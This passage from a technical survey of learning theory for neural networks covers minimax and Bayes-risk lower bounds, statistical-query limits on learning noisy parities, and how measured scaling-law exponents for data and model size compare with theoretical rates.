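where the factor g is small if the unit is active on few training inputs. Inputs on which a unit is inactive contribute nothing to the curvature in its weights, so a unit that is rarely active can have a very large weight. For inputs uniform on the unit ball, g is of order (1 − |t|)^(d+2). With ten inputs, the unit 10·max(0, u·x − 0.9) rises to 1 at the edge of the ball. It is active on about one input in 70,000 and uses up only 10⁻¹¹ of the allowance, ignoring constants.

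The lower bound is for the class of bounded functions for which this weighted sum stays below a constant. The hard candidates consist of units that are active only in thin caps at the edge of the ball. A cap of depth ε² has a width of order ε, so about ε^(−(d−1)) separate caps fit around the ball. Each cap has one unit, which rises to height 1 and has a positive or negative sign. The weighted sum over all the units is only of order ε^(d+3), so every pattern of signs belongs to the class, and a pattern contains about ε^(−(d−1)) bits.

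Each cap has a volume of order ε^(d+1). Two patterns that differ in a fixed fraction of the caps are therefore at a squared distance of order

ε^(−(d−1)) × ε^(d+1) = ε².

By Fano's inequality, the learner cannot identify the pattern while nε²/σ² is below a small multiple of ε^(−(d−1)). The balance is at ε^(d+1) = σ²/n, and the minimax risk is at least of order

(σ²/n)^(2/(d+1)).

The bumps in a smooth function must get lower as they get narrower, but here the height stays at 1. With ten inputs the exponent is 0.18, so halving the error takes 45 times as much data. The exponent for networks of small weight norm is 0.57. Stone's rate also has an exponent of 0.18 for arbitrary functions of ten inputs with about 1.1 derivatives.

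This argument also works without noise. At the balance point with σ = 1, a cap contains one training input on average, up to constants, so a fixed fraction of the caps contain none. Even exact outputs then give no information about the signs in those caps. Liang and colleagues prove the same rate for noiseless data.

The theorem takes a minimum over all estimators, so it measures how hard the targets are for a learner who knows only that they belong to the class. It does not show that gradient descent returns a poor function for any particular target. A companion theorem, which is closer to the algorithm, shows that for any way of estimating the test error from the data, there are a data distribution and a stable solution for which the estimate is wrong by at least order n^(−2/(d+1)). This is still a worst case over stable solutions, and gradient descent may reach better ones.

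Liang and colleagues also prove an upper bound for stable solutions, with exponent 0.05 for ten inputs, but it relies on a very strong condition, which they call mild. At every training example, the fitted function must be at least as close to the noisy output as the true function is. A function that lies 0.01 above the truth everywhere violates this at every example where the noise is below 0.005, which is about half of them.

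Their experiments bear more directly on training. The target was a linear function, about as easy as a target can be, with σ = 1. With five inputs, as the number of examples n grew from 32 to 512, the error under plain gradient descent fell only like n^(−0.1). With weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, it fell faster than n^(−0.5). With ten inputs and 512 examples, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.9 gave an error of about 1.1, and each unit was active on at most a tenth of the data. Always predicting zero would give an error of 0.083, and the network with weight decay reached 0.055. The runs with weight decay also used a much smaller step size, so the comparison does not separate the effect of weight decay from that of step size.

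The theory covers networks with one hidden layer and inputs distributed uniformly on a ball. Learning is harder near the edge of the ball. With one input, the lower bound over the whole interval is n^(−1/2), whereas earlier work found matching bounds of n^(−4/5) strictly inside the interval.

### Training that is blind to the arrangement of the inputs

Symmetry makes it possible to show that one particular target is hard, which a minimax bound normally cannot do. Suppose we train a fully connected network by stochastic gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights, then train again with all the training inputs rotated. Rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the second trained network is the first with its inputs rotated, up to the randomness of training. If the inputs are also Gaussian, the method has the same risk on a target and on every rotated copy of it. It can therefore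 learn one only if it can learn them all, so Fano's method, applied to the set of copies, gives a lower bound for the original target.

Wang and Wu use this argument to compare three architectures on a single target. The input has 4d independent Gaussian entries, grouped in pairs. The target computes x₁² − x₂² for each pair, adds these differences over each half of the input, multiplies the two sums, divides by d, and clips the result. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every pair. A locally connected network also operates on pairs but has separate weights for each one. In a fully connected network, every unit receives all the inputs.

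For the locally connected network, the relevant symmetry is swapping the two inputs of a pair, which flips the sign of their difference, so the learner has to find about 2d unknown signs. Each example provides information at most proportional to 1/σ², so learning takes at least on the order of σ²d examples. Rotations have about 8d² free angles, so the corresponding bound is of order σ²d². A convolutional network has no such signs to find because its shared weights give every pair the same sign.

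| Network | Symmetry of training | Examples needed, at least | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Any rotation | σ²d² | no bound proved |
| Locally connected | Swaps within pairs | σ²d | d·log⁴(d) |
| Convolutional | None used | no bound proved | log²(d), times (log log d)³ |

The entries are bounds on the number of examples needed to reach a fixed small error, ignoring constants. For d = 1,000 and σ = 1, the convolutional network needs a few hundred examples by this count, and the locally connected one needs at least 1,000. The bounds separate locally connected from fully connected networks only in larger problems. At d = 1,000, the upper bound for locally connected networks is 2.3 million, which is more than the lower bound of 1 million for fully connected ones. The upper bound falls below the lower bound at about d = 5,500, or 22,000 inputs.

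The lower bounds hold for any number of training steps, but the upper bounds apply to the network that fits best under a penalty, which training may not find. The convolutional network also suits the target, because its first and last layers use squared ReLU units. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, scales the step for each weight separately, so training is no longer symmetric under rotations of the inputs, only under reorderings of them. Since 4d inputs have (4d)! orderings, the same method can give a lower bound of order d·log(d) at most, instead of d². The bound for locally connected networks covers both Adam and stochastic gradient descent.

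### Learning in a reasonable time

None of these arguments limits computing time, which can be the obstacle even when data are plentiful. Parities are again an example. Suppose the input is 100 random signs and the target is the product of an unknown subset of them, plus Gaussian noise with σ = 1. A network with one hidden layer can compute any such product, because the product of k signs depends only on their sum, alternating between +1 and −1 as the sum rises in steps of two. A piecewise linear function through these points needs only k ReLU units and an output bias.

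Four hundred examples are enough to find the right subset by comparing the training errors of all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, with a failure probability below one in a hundred million. But at a billion subsets a second, the search would take 40 trillion years.

Statistical-query lower bounds address whether a cleverer method could avoid the search, for methods that use the data only through averages. In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner chooses a function of an example and receives its average over the data distribution, with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent is close to this model, since the part of the gradient that depends on the target is an average of the output times a known function of the input. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, so a million examples correspond to a τ of about 0.001.

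When the learner queries the average of y·q(x), where q has an average square of at most 1, the exact answer for a subset is the correlation between q and that subset's parity. Parities of different subsets are orthogonal, so the squares of these correlations add up to at most 1 over all subsets, and at most 1/τ² subsets can have a correlation above τ in absolute value. For all the others, 0 is an acceptable answer, so a reply of 0 rules out at most 1/τ² subsets. Other queries about x and y don't help, because averaging over the noise reduces them to this kind. The learner therefore needs about τ²·2ᵈ queries, which for d = 100 and a million examples is about 10²⁴.

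The same count explains why the network in the experiment with 30 inputs was able to succeed. With 10,000 examples, one query can rule out up to 10,000 of the 27,405 products of four signs, so the bound does not prevent learning in that case.

The difficulty also arises with inputs other than random signs. Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and colleagues proved in 2020 that for Gaussian inputs and networks with one hidden layer of k ReLU units, the complexity of statistical-query methods grows like d to a power proportional to k.

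A method that uses individual examples can escape these bounds. Without noise, each example of a parity is a linear equation in binary arithmetic, and Gaussian elimination on slightly more than 100 examples finds the subset in a fraction of a second. With σ = 0.1, rounding each output to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes the noise, and elimination still works. With σ = 1, rounding gives the wrong sign for 16% of the examples, and elimination fails because it needs about 100 correct equations at once. Cryptographers have long assumed that no efficient method solves this noisy version. The bound also doesn't apply to every run of gradient descent, because the model allows the worst possible error within τ, while real gradients contain random errors.

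Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from a moderate number of noisy examples. If they are right, no efficient algorithm can find the best-fitting network with one hidden layer in every problem, because such an algorithm could also learn those parities. The upper bounds for least squares over networks, including those that match the minimax rate, assume that the best-fitting network has been found.

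## Average error when the true network is drawn at random

Minimax risk is based on each method's error on its worst target, which may be very different from the targets that occur in practice. An alternative is to draw the target from a known probability distribution, called a prior. The lowest average error that any estimator can reach is then the Bayes risk of the prior. For squared error, the best estimator averages the predictions of all possible targets, weighted by each target's probability given the training data.

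### Why every Bayes risk is a lower bound

For any estimator f̂ and any prior on the class F,

Bayes risk ≤ average of R(f̂, f*) over the prior ≤ largest R(f̂, f*) over F.

This holds for every f̂, so the Bayes risk is at most the minimax risk, which is the smallest possible value of the right-hand side. Le Cam's and Fano's methods apply this inequality with a prior that gives equal weight to each candidate.

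The Gaussian mean shows how tight the bound can be. If θ comes from a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ², the average risk of α times the sample mean is

τ²(1 − α)² + α²σ²/n.

The minimum is at α = nτ²/(nτ² + σ²), where the average risk equals

σ²τ²/(nτ² + σ²).

The best estimator for this prior is a multiple of the sample mean, so this is the Bayes risk. The Bayes risk approaches the minimax risk, σ²/n, as τ grows, but is below that for every normal prior.

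A prior with the largest possible Bayes risk is called least favourable. If the best estimator for some prior has the same risk at every target, its average risk equals its worst risk, so the Bayes risk equals the minimax risk and the prior is least favourable. For the 100 coin tosses, the adjusted fraction of heads that attains the minimax risk is the best estimator for a prior density proportional to p⁴(1 − p)⁴. Its risk is the same for every coin, so this prior is least favourable. For a Gaussian mean between −0.1 and 0.1, with n = 100 and σ = 1, the least favourable prior puts half its weight on each endpoint. The minimax risk is then 0.0045, slightly below the worst-case risk of 0.005 for half the sample mean.

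Symmetry also produces least favourable priors. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on a weight vector of length 1. Rotating the inputs turns the learning problem for one weight vector into the problem for any other. Under a uniform prior on directions, the best estimator therefore has the same risk for every weight vector, so its average risk equals its worst-case risk.

### Single-layer networks

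For random networks, physicists and mathematicians have calculated the Bayes risk, including constants, in the limit where the number of inputs d and the sample size n grow in proportion. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proves the formula for outputs that depend on a single weighted sum of random inputs, with independent random weights. The error depends on one number, the overlap between the true weights and a weight vector drawn from their distribution given the data. The overlap maximises an explicit function that also depends on n/d. If that function has two peaks, a small change in n/d can change which peak is higher, and the error then jumps.

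When every weight is +1 or −1 and the output is the sign of the weighted sum, the average error is positive below about 1.249 examples per input and zero above that. With 1,000 inputs, the threshold is about 1,249 examples.

A rough count explains the jump. For Gaussian inputs, a weight vector with a fraction δ of its signs wrong misclassifies a fraction arccos(1 − 2δ)/π of inputs. With 1% of the signs wrong, this is already 6%, so a moderate sample rules out vectors very close to the truth. Vectors further away misclassify more inputs, but there are far more of them, about e^(dH(δ)), where H(δ) = −δ·log δ − (1 − δ)·log(1 − δ). Each one agrees with all n labels with probability (1 − arccos(1 − 2δ)/π)ⁿ. The product of these two is the expected number of wrong vectors that fit all the labels, and it vanishes for every δ once n/d exceeds 1.45. The last vectors to be ruled out have about 15%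 of their signs wrong and misclassify a quarter of the inputs, so the error falls to zero without passing through small values. The true threshold is lower than 1.45 because a few unusual training sets, which huge numbers of wrong vectors fit, inflate the expected number.

The exact minimax risk of this class also has this jump. Flipping the sign of an input turns one weight vector into another, so the uniform prior on sign vectors is least favourable. A minimax rate does not show the jump because it ignores constants, and the jump occurs at a particular constant multiple of d.

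Barbier and colleagues also studied an output that is +1 if the weighted sum is large in either direction and −1 otherwise. With the cut-off at 0.6745, where both outputs are equally common, the best possible predictions are no better than guessing with fewer than one example per input and perfect with more. No rule with two possible outputs could allow perfect prediction from fewer examples, because n such outputs can identify the signs of at most n of the d weights.

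Other weight distributions give smooth error curves. If each weight is zero with some probability and otherwise normal, the error of the sign model falls steadily as n/d grows. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) extends the sign model to training sets in which a fixed fraction of the labels are random, and calculates that the error still falls like d/n, the parametric rate.

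### Committee machines

A committee machine has one hidden layer of K units, each of which outputs +1 or −1, and it outputs their majority vote. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) proves the formula for its Bayes risk under one technical assumption, which the paper leaves unproved. With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, the error starts to fall quickly at about 2.04 examples per input. The best estimates of the two weight vectors are identical until that point and differ beyond it. With weights of ±1, the error drops to zero at 1.54 examples per input.

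For many hidden units, still far fewer than the inputs, the change is abrupt. Aubin and colleagues measure error as half the mean squared error with outputs of ±1, so always predicting zero scores 0.5. The error first settles at 0.28. It stays there until there are 7.65 examples per weight, then drops suddenly and eventually falls like

1.25 × (number of weights)/n.

With 1,000 inputs and 20 units, the drop comes at about 153,000 examples.

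On the plateau, the learner can learn only the sum of the K weight vectors, because it cannot yet tell the units apart. Even if it knew that sum exactly, its error would be arccos(2/π)/π, or about 0.28. After the drop, the error follows the parametric rate with a known constant, whereas the general lower and upper bounds for networks often differ by factors of hundreds. The efficient algorithm that Aubin and colleagues tested stays on the plateau well past the sample size at which the optimal error drops.

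### Networks as wide as their inputs

*Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2023) covers networks of any fixed depth with Gaussian weights, where the width of every layer grows in proportion to d. When n also grows in proportion to d, their formula gives the same Bayes risk as for a linear function observed with extra noise, where the non-linear part of the network acts as the extra noise.

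For one hidden layer with activation tanh(2z), weights of variance 1 and no noise in the outputs, the target's average square is 0.635. The linear part accounts for 0.532 of this and the rest, 0.103, looks like noise. The error e in the linear part then solves

e = 0.532 / (1 + 0.532·(n/d)/(0.103 + e)),

and the total error is 0.103 + e.

| Examples per input | Lowest average error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.635 |
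| 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.114 |
| Very many, but still proportional to d | 0.103 |

Ridge regression with the right penalty reaches this optimum, so at these sample sizes a neural network cannot beat a linear method on average. Cui and colleagues derived the formula from conjectures about how such networks behave. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work proved the reduction to a linear model.

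The plateau ends when n grows like d², which is the order of the number of weights. In an experiment with 30 inputs and 20 hidden units, Cui and colleagues trained a network with Adam to an error of about 10⁻⁵, a thousandth of a kernel method's error.

*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) gave the first exact formula for the average error at this larger sample size, for quadratic activations. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studied general activations with one hidden layer and found a sudden transition as the number of samples grows. Before the transition, the learner can recover only the linear and quadratic parts of the target, and the error falls slowly. Afterwards, the learner's individual hidden units line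 up with those of the true network, and the error falls faster.

The same group's later work on deep networks shows that layers close to the input line up with the target's first, and that deeper targets need more data. These results rely on the replica method, a non-rigorous calculation from the physics of disordered materials, although Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues had confirmed its predictions for single-layer models. Simulations with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units agree with the theory, but they were started close to the true weights.

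### Units of unequal strength

In the committee machine, every hidden unit has the same output weight. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) instead gives the i-th of k hidden units an output weight proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1/2. The learner knows the output weights and has to find the incoming weight vectors, which are orthogonal and of length 1.

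Learning a unit adds an error of order d/n, since it has d incoming weights. Leaving it out adds its squared output weight, of order i^(−2β). A unit is therefore worth learning only if i^(−2β) exceeds d/n, up to constants, and the number of learnable units is about (n/d)^(1/(2β)). Their theory makes this precise: for activations such as tanh, unit i is learnable only when

(n/d)·vᵢ²/(σ² + error)

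exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation, where vᵢ is its output weight. As n grows the units cross the threshold one after another, and each crossing lowers the error suddenly. Over many units the steps blend into a power law, until every unit is learnable and the error falls like 1/n. The table ignores constants and uses d = 200 and k = 100.

| β | Error while some units are still hidden | Sample size at which 1/n begins |
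|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | n^(−1/3) | 200,000 |
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 2 million |
| 2 | n^(−3/4) | 20 billion |

With β = 1, the error falls like 1/√n at first and then like 1/n, as it does for wide networks with bounded total weight. The reason is the same: the number of units worth learning grows like √n until all of them have been learned. A steeper ranking of the units gives a rate faster than 1/√n, and a flatter one gives a slower rate.

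These rates also hold in the worst case. With Gaussian inputs, a rotation can turn any set of k orthogonal weight vectors into any other, so the uniform prior is least favourable. The Bayes risk in Nguyen and Barbier is therefore the exact minimax risk for networks with those output weights.

Adding a second hidden layer of comparable width removes the slow stage. Only the linear part is then learnable until n is of order k₁d, the number of weights in the first layer. After that, the error falls like k₁d/n for any output weights.

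Nguyen and Barbier did not prove their formulas. Their simulations matched the predicted errors but started with the units predicted to be learnable set to their true values, so they do not test how many units are learnable. The sudden jumps depend on the activation, and a single ReLU unit has none. In their experiments, networks trained with Adam followed both power laws closely when their width was near the number of learnable units. Wider networks did worse because they fitted noise in the hidden units.

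In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) prove similar laws for a related class, where the number of units stays fixed as d grows and each unit computes an even function. The i-th unit becomes detectable at a sample size of order i^(2γ)·d, where γ plays the role of β. For γ = 1, the tenth unit therefore needs a hundred times as much data as the first. The resulting rates equal known minimax rates for linear models whose coefficients shrink in the same way. A spectral method attains these rates without using γ or the form of the functions.

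Sudden drops also occur for particular training methods. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) calculate the test error of an attention layer trained with a penalty on the squared weights. An attention layer is the part of a language model that selects which words to use. At critical sample sizes, different parts of the layer begin to learn different features of the data. The calculation covers only this training method, so a better estimator might find those features with less data.

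### The dispute over the worst case

In a 1951 review of Wald's book, the statistician Leonard Savage objected that the minimax criterion is too pessimistic. It is based on the least favourable truth even when experience makes that truth very unlikely, and for some losses it leads to ignoring the evidence, however much there is. Savage preferred to compare each decision's loss with the lowest loss possible for someone who knew the truth. This makes no difference here, because a learner who knows the target already has zero squared estimation error.

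The result can still be criticized as pessimistic, because the hard targets for wide networks have about √n equally weak units, a number that grows with the sample size n, whereas a real target's number of units stays fixed.

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise in 1952, in which the statistician limits the worst-case risk to somewhat above the minimax risk and chooses the estimator with the lowest average risk within that limit. In the earlier Gaussian mean example, with n = 100, σ = 1 and a normal prior with τ = 0.1, a simple rule based on this idea halves the sample mean if it lies within 0.1 of zero and otherwise moves it 0.05 towards zero.

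| Estimator | Average risk under the prior | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Half the sample mean | 0.005 | unbounded |
| Halve, but move by at most 0.05 | 0.0064 | 0.0125 |

The third rule gets most of the benefit of the prior and costs little if the prior is wrong.

Defenders of the minimax criterion reply that it needs no prior, and that a credible prior for neural networks is hard to find. Gaussian weights are convenient, but they make a wide tanh network mostly linear and almost never produce a function like the sawtooth. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody knows the model that generated the data. Nguyen and Barbier base their power law on the spectra of natural images and on word frequencies, and concede that neither measures how much each hidden unit matters. Yet the exponent β of that power law alone determines whether the error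 falls like n^(−1/3) or n^(−3/4).

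## Experiments that measure how error falls with more data

Experiments can measure a learning curve, which is the test error of one training method on one task at several sample sizes n. They cannot measure a minimax risk, because that would require testing every estimator on every target in the class. Researchers have compared the slopes of learning curves with the rates 1/n and 1/√n, and with Stone's rate for smooth functions.

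### Image and housing data

Golestaneh and colleagues trained nine ReLU networks on growing subsets of four public datasets. MNIST has 60,000 small training images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST has the same number of clothing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour photographs in ten classes. The California housing task is to predict a price from eight numbers, with 15,000 examples used for training. The subsets grew in steps of 500 images or 200 housing examples.

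| Dataset | One hidden layer | Deeper network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 units | 4 layers of 128 | yes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 units | 3 layers of 100 | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 units | none | yes |
| California housing | none | 5 layers of 300 | no |

For each network they fitted two curves to the test errors, c + α/√n and c + β/n, choosing the positive constants by least squares. The 1/√n curve fitted better all nine times.

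The test compares only two exponents, so the one that fits better may still be far from the true exponent. Suppose the true error is a constant plus n^(−a), measured exactly at 500, 1,000, …, 60,000 images. By a least-squares calculation, c + α/√n then fits better than c + β/n whenever a is below about 0.73, so the test would favor 1/√n even if the true exponent were 0.1.

The curve c + β/n was also unlikely to fit well, because the parametric rate applies when examples far outnumber weights. The smallest of the fully connected networks, for Fashion-MNIST, has about 80,000 weights for 60,000 images, and the housing network has about 364,000 weights for 15,000 examples. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) trained networks with roughly 1,000 weights on far more examples from standard datasets. The gap between the test loss and its limit shrank like 1/n for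 every combination of dataset, architecture and loss they tried. That limit is the loss the same small network would reach with unlimited data, which can be well above the noise.

Eight of the nine curves of Golestaneh and colleagues come from classification with cross-entropy loss, the average of −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Their theorem covers regression with Gaussian inputs and noise. The excess of cross-entropy over its lowest possible value is a KL divergence, which behaves like a squared error when errors are small, so the exponents are roughly comparable. However, the lowest possible value for these images is unknown, so it has to be estimated through c in the fit. *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence* (Meir, Sardi and colleagues, 2022) instead fits the results for handwritten digits with a power law that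 falls to zero. Golestaneh and colleagues' only regression task, housing, has eight inputs, fewer than the ten that the proof needs.

The lower bound describes the worst case, so an experiment on MNIST would neither confirm nor refute it, even if the error fell exactly as 1/√n or as 1/n.

### Simulations with a known target

Du and colleagues removed most of these unknowns by generating the data themselves. The target was one of the linear networks in their theorems, the inputs were standard Gaussian, and the program added the noise. Because they knew f*, they could compute the squared estimation error directly, without fitting a constant.

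Their first target was a convolutional filter with average pooling on 64 inputs. They trained two models by gradient descent, one with only the filter's m weights and one with 64 free weights, and varied m, the stride and the sample size n. The filter model was always more accurate. Its error fell as n grew, rose as m grew, and did not change with the stride.

For this target we can calculate exactly what the curve should be. The output is the filter multiplied by the sum of the input segments, so learning it is linear regression on m Gaussian features. Least squares then has a risk of

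σ²m/(n − m − 1)

for n above m + 1, whatever the filter and the stride. With σ = 1, m = 8 and n = 640 this is 0.013, compared with 0.11 for the model with 64 weights. Because the risk is the same for every filter, a single simulated curve is also the worst-case curve, and a comparison with the theorem makes sense in a way it can't for MNIST.

With learned pooling and a filter of eight weights, the total number of weights depends on the stride. At stride 1 the convolutional model has 57 pooling weights and 65 weights in total, about as many as the unrestricted model, and the two performed similarly. At strides of 4 and 8 it has 23 and 16 weights, and it performed better than the unrestricted model. The recurrent network read 50 inputs at each of 50 steps. An unrestricted model of the same inputs has 2,500 coefficients and needed many more examples than the recurrent network.

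These results support counting weights, but Du and colleagues compared them with the theory only qualitatively. They didn't fit an exponent or give the noise level in describing the simulations. All the networks were linear, so the simulations provide no evidence about ReLU units.

### Exponents measured at scale

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured learning curves for much larger tasks of interest to industry. At Baidu, they trained models on subsets of the training data that roughly doubled in size, and searched at each size for the model that did best on held-out data. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. On every task, the error followed a power law n^(−a) over a wide range of training-set sizes n.

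| Task | Error measure | Exponent a | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Cross-entropy | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting characters | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| German–English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| ImageNet photographs | Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 7 times |
| ImageNet photographs | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
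| ImageNet photographs | Right class not in top five | 0.488 | 4 times |

Hestness and colleagues expected an exponent of 0.5 or 1, based on theory. They found that a better architecture lowered the error curve without making it steeper. In the ImageNet rows, the same networks can have quite different exponents depending on how one counts errors.

The best-known early study of language models is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020). Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, give its data exponent as 0.095, close to the value given above for characters.

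Measurements from the past year or so cover a wider range. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports 0.03 for satellite images, after the researchers removed runs they judged to be training failures. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports 0.059 for models of particle collisions. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports 0.54 for chemistry, and *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports 0.57 for a model of single cells. All of these are below 0.73, so the test used by Golestaneh and colleagues would probably have favoured 1/√n for each.

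Among recent experiments, those on tabular data most closely match the regression problem in the theorems. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) used eight real datasets, with training sets from 10,000 to about ten million examples. On many tasks the error was still falling at the largest sizes, but on a financial forecasting task it had largely levelled off at around a million examples.

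Neural networks and decision-tree methods had similar curves within each task, which agrees with Hestness and colleagues. When Rubachev and colleagues fitted power laws, one exponent per task did almost as well as a separate exponent for each method, except on the financial task. But when they tested on data from later periods, more training data made predictions worse on several tasks if they had tuned the networks on data resembling the training set. The minimax theorems don't cover this case because they assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

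### The constant changes the exponent

Many of the small exponents come from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of n. If the loss is E + B·n^(−a), the slope of that line at a given n is

a × (loss − E)/loss.

When the part of the loss above E is a fifth of the total, a true exponent of 0.5 looks like 0.1. This bias matters for language, where E is positive because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out E changed the fitted exponent for model size by almost a factor of two for the Pythia models, a public family of language models.

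Including a constant doesn't fully solve the problem, because when a curve is still falling slowly, a higher floor with a large exponent and a lower floor with a small exponent can fit it about equally well. In the particle-collision fit, the data could not determine E, and the researchers used a value near zero although they knew the true floor was positive. I would therefore treat 0.03 and 0.059 as descriptions of the curve over the measured range, not as rates.

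### Data, model size and compute

Studies of large models usually vary the number of weights N as well as the number of examples n. The standard formula, named after the 2022 language model Chinchilla, is

loss = E + A/N^b + B/n^a.

Minimax rates describe only the last term. The middle term is the error that remains when the network is too small, however much data it has. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that training takes about 6Nn arithmetic operations if the model sees each example once, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on less data. With the best split, both terms shrink together as compute grows, and the excess loss falls with exponent ab/(a + b). For Chinchilla, with a = 0.28 and b = 0.34, that exponent is 0.15. Halving the excess loss therefore takes about 90 times the compute, whereas halving the data term alone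 takes 12 times the data. An exponent read off a plot against compute is therefore not comparable to a minimax rate.

The formula's two terms are also independent, which implies that extra data helps small and large models equally. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found instead that the gain from extra data increased with model size, so a data exponent measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

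### Dimension and smoothness

Bahri and colleagues explain the exponents by the dimension of the data. Suppose the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d, the outputs have no noise, and the network passes through every training example. The distance from a new input to its nearest training example shrinks like n^(−1/d). If the network is nearly linear between examples, its error is on the order of that distance squared, so the squared error falls like n^(−4/d). *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) had proposed the same exponent for how error falls with model size.

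Stone's exponent for functions with s derivatives is 2s/(2s + d), or 4/(4 + d) for s = 2. Noise adds the 4 to the denominator, because the learner has to average over several neighbours. With d = 10, the exponent is 0.4 without noise and 0.29 with it.

Bahri and colleagues trained one network on the exact outputs of another and varied the number of input dimensions, d. The exponent describing how error fell with more data followed 4/d. On standard image datasets, they called the relationship between the exponent and d "less clear".

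A measured exponent a can also be put into Stone's formula. Solving a = 2s/(2s + d) gives

d/s = 2(1 − a)/a.

For ImageNet, a = 0.35 gives d/s = 3.7. Havrilla and Liao quote an estimate of about 40 for the dimension of ImageNet, so the target would need about 11 derivatives. With two derivatives, the formula predicts an exponent of 0.09, far below the measured 0.35. The target may have additional structure, such as being a composition of simpler functions, or the dimension estimate may be too high. For the chemistry models, an exponent of 0.54 means a dimension of 7.4 under the rule 4/d and 3.4 under Stone's formula with s = 2. Which dimension is right depends on an assumption about noise that can't be tested from the curve.

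Havrilla and Liao tested Stone's formula more strictly by estimating the dimension d separately, from the vectors that a trained model assigns to words. They trained language models with 125 million weights on web pages, database code and children's stories. With s = 1, the formula predicted exponents within 0.02 of the measured ones, which lay between 0.1 and 0.15.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They assumed s = 1 rather than measuring it, and s = 1/2 would roughly halve the prediction. Their estimate of d for one text collection rose from 15.6 to 20 when they used a larger model to produce the vectors. This lowers the prediction from 0.114 to 0.091, a change as large as the claimed accuracy. They also fitted straight lines without a constant. Their theorem is an upper bound for exact outputs, and in that setting copying the output of the nearest training example already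 gives a smaller error than their bound, of order n^(−2/d).

### A test without the dimension

In the same theory a network of N weights can approximate the target with a squared error of order N^(−2s/d). Writing b for 2s/d, Stone's exponent becomes

a = b/(1 + b),

so a measured exponent for model size predicts the one for data, with no need to know d or s. Havrilla and Liao applied this to GPT-2 and Chinchilla. The table adds the chemistry, single-cell and particle models, and an earlier particle study whose exponents appear in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026).

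| Models | Model-size exponent b | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chemistry | about 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Single cells | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Particles, earlier study | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Particles, 2026 | 0.225 | 0.18 | 0.059 |

The prediction is close for the first three rows and three times too high for the last. Uncertainty about the constant E could explain some of the misses.

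Even the close rows do not show that smoothness is the cause. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives power laws from how often different situations occur. Suppose the k-th most common situation has probability proportional to k^(−(1+g)), and a learner handles a situation correctly once it has seen it. After n examples, it has typically seen the situations with probability above 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/(1+g)) most common ones. The error is the total probability of the rest, which is of order n^(−g/(1+g)).

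With g = 1, the error falls like 1/√n, although the model has no noise and no dimension. With g = 0.1, the exponent is 0.09, similar to those of language models. If all K situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially, like e^(−n/K). If a model can store only the N most common situations, its error is of order N^(−g), so the exponents again satisfy a = b/(1 + b). An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by changing how often situations occur while keeping the dimension of the inputs fixed.
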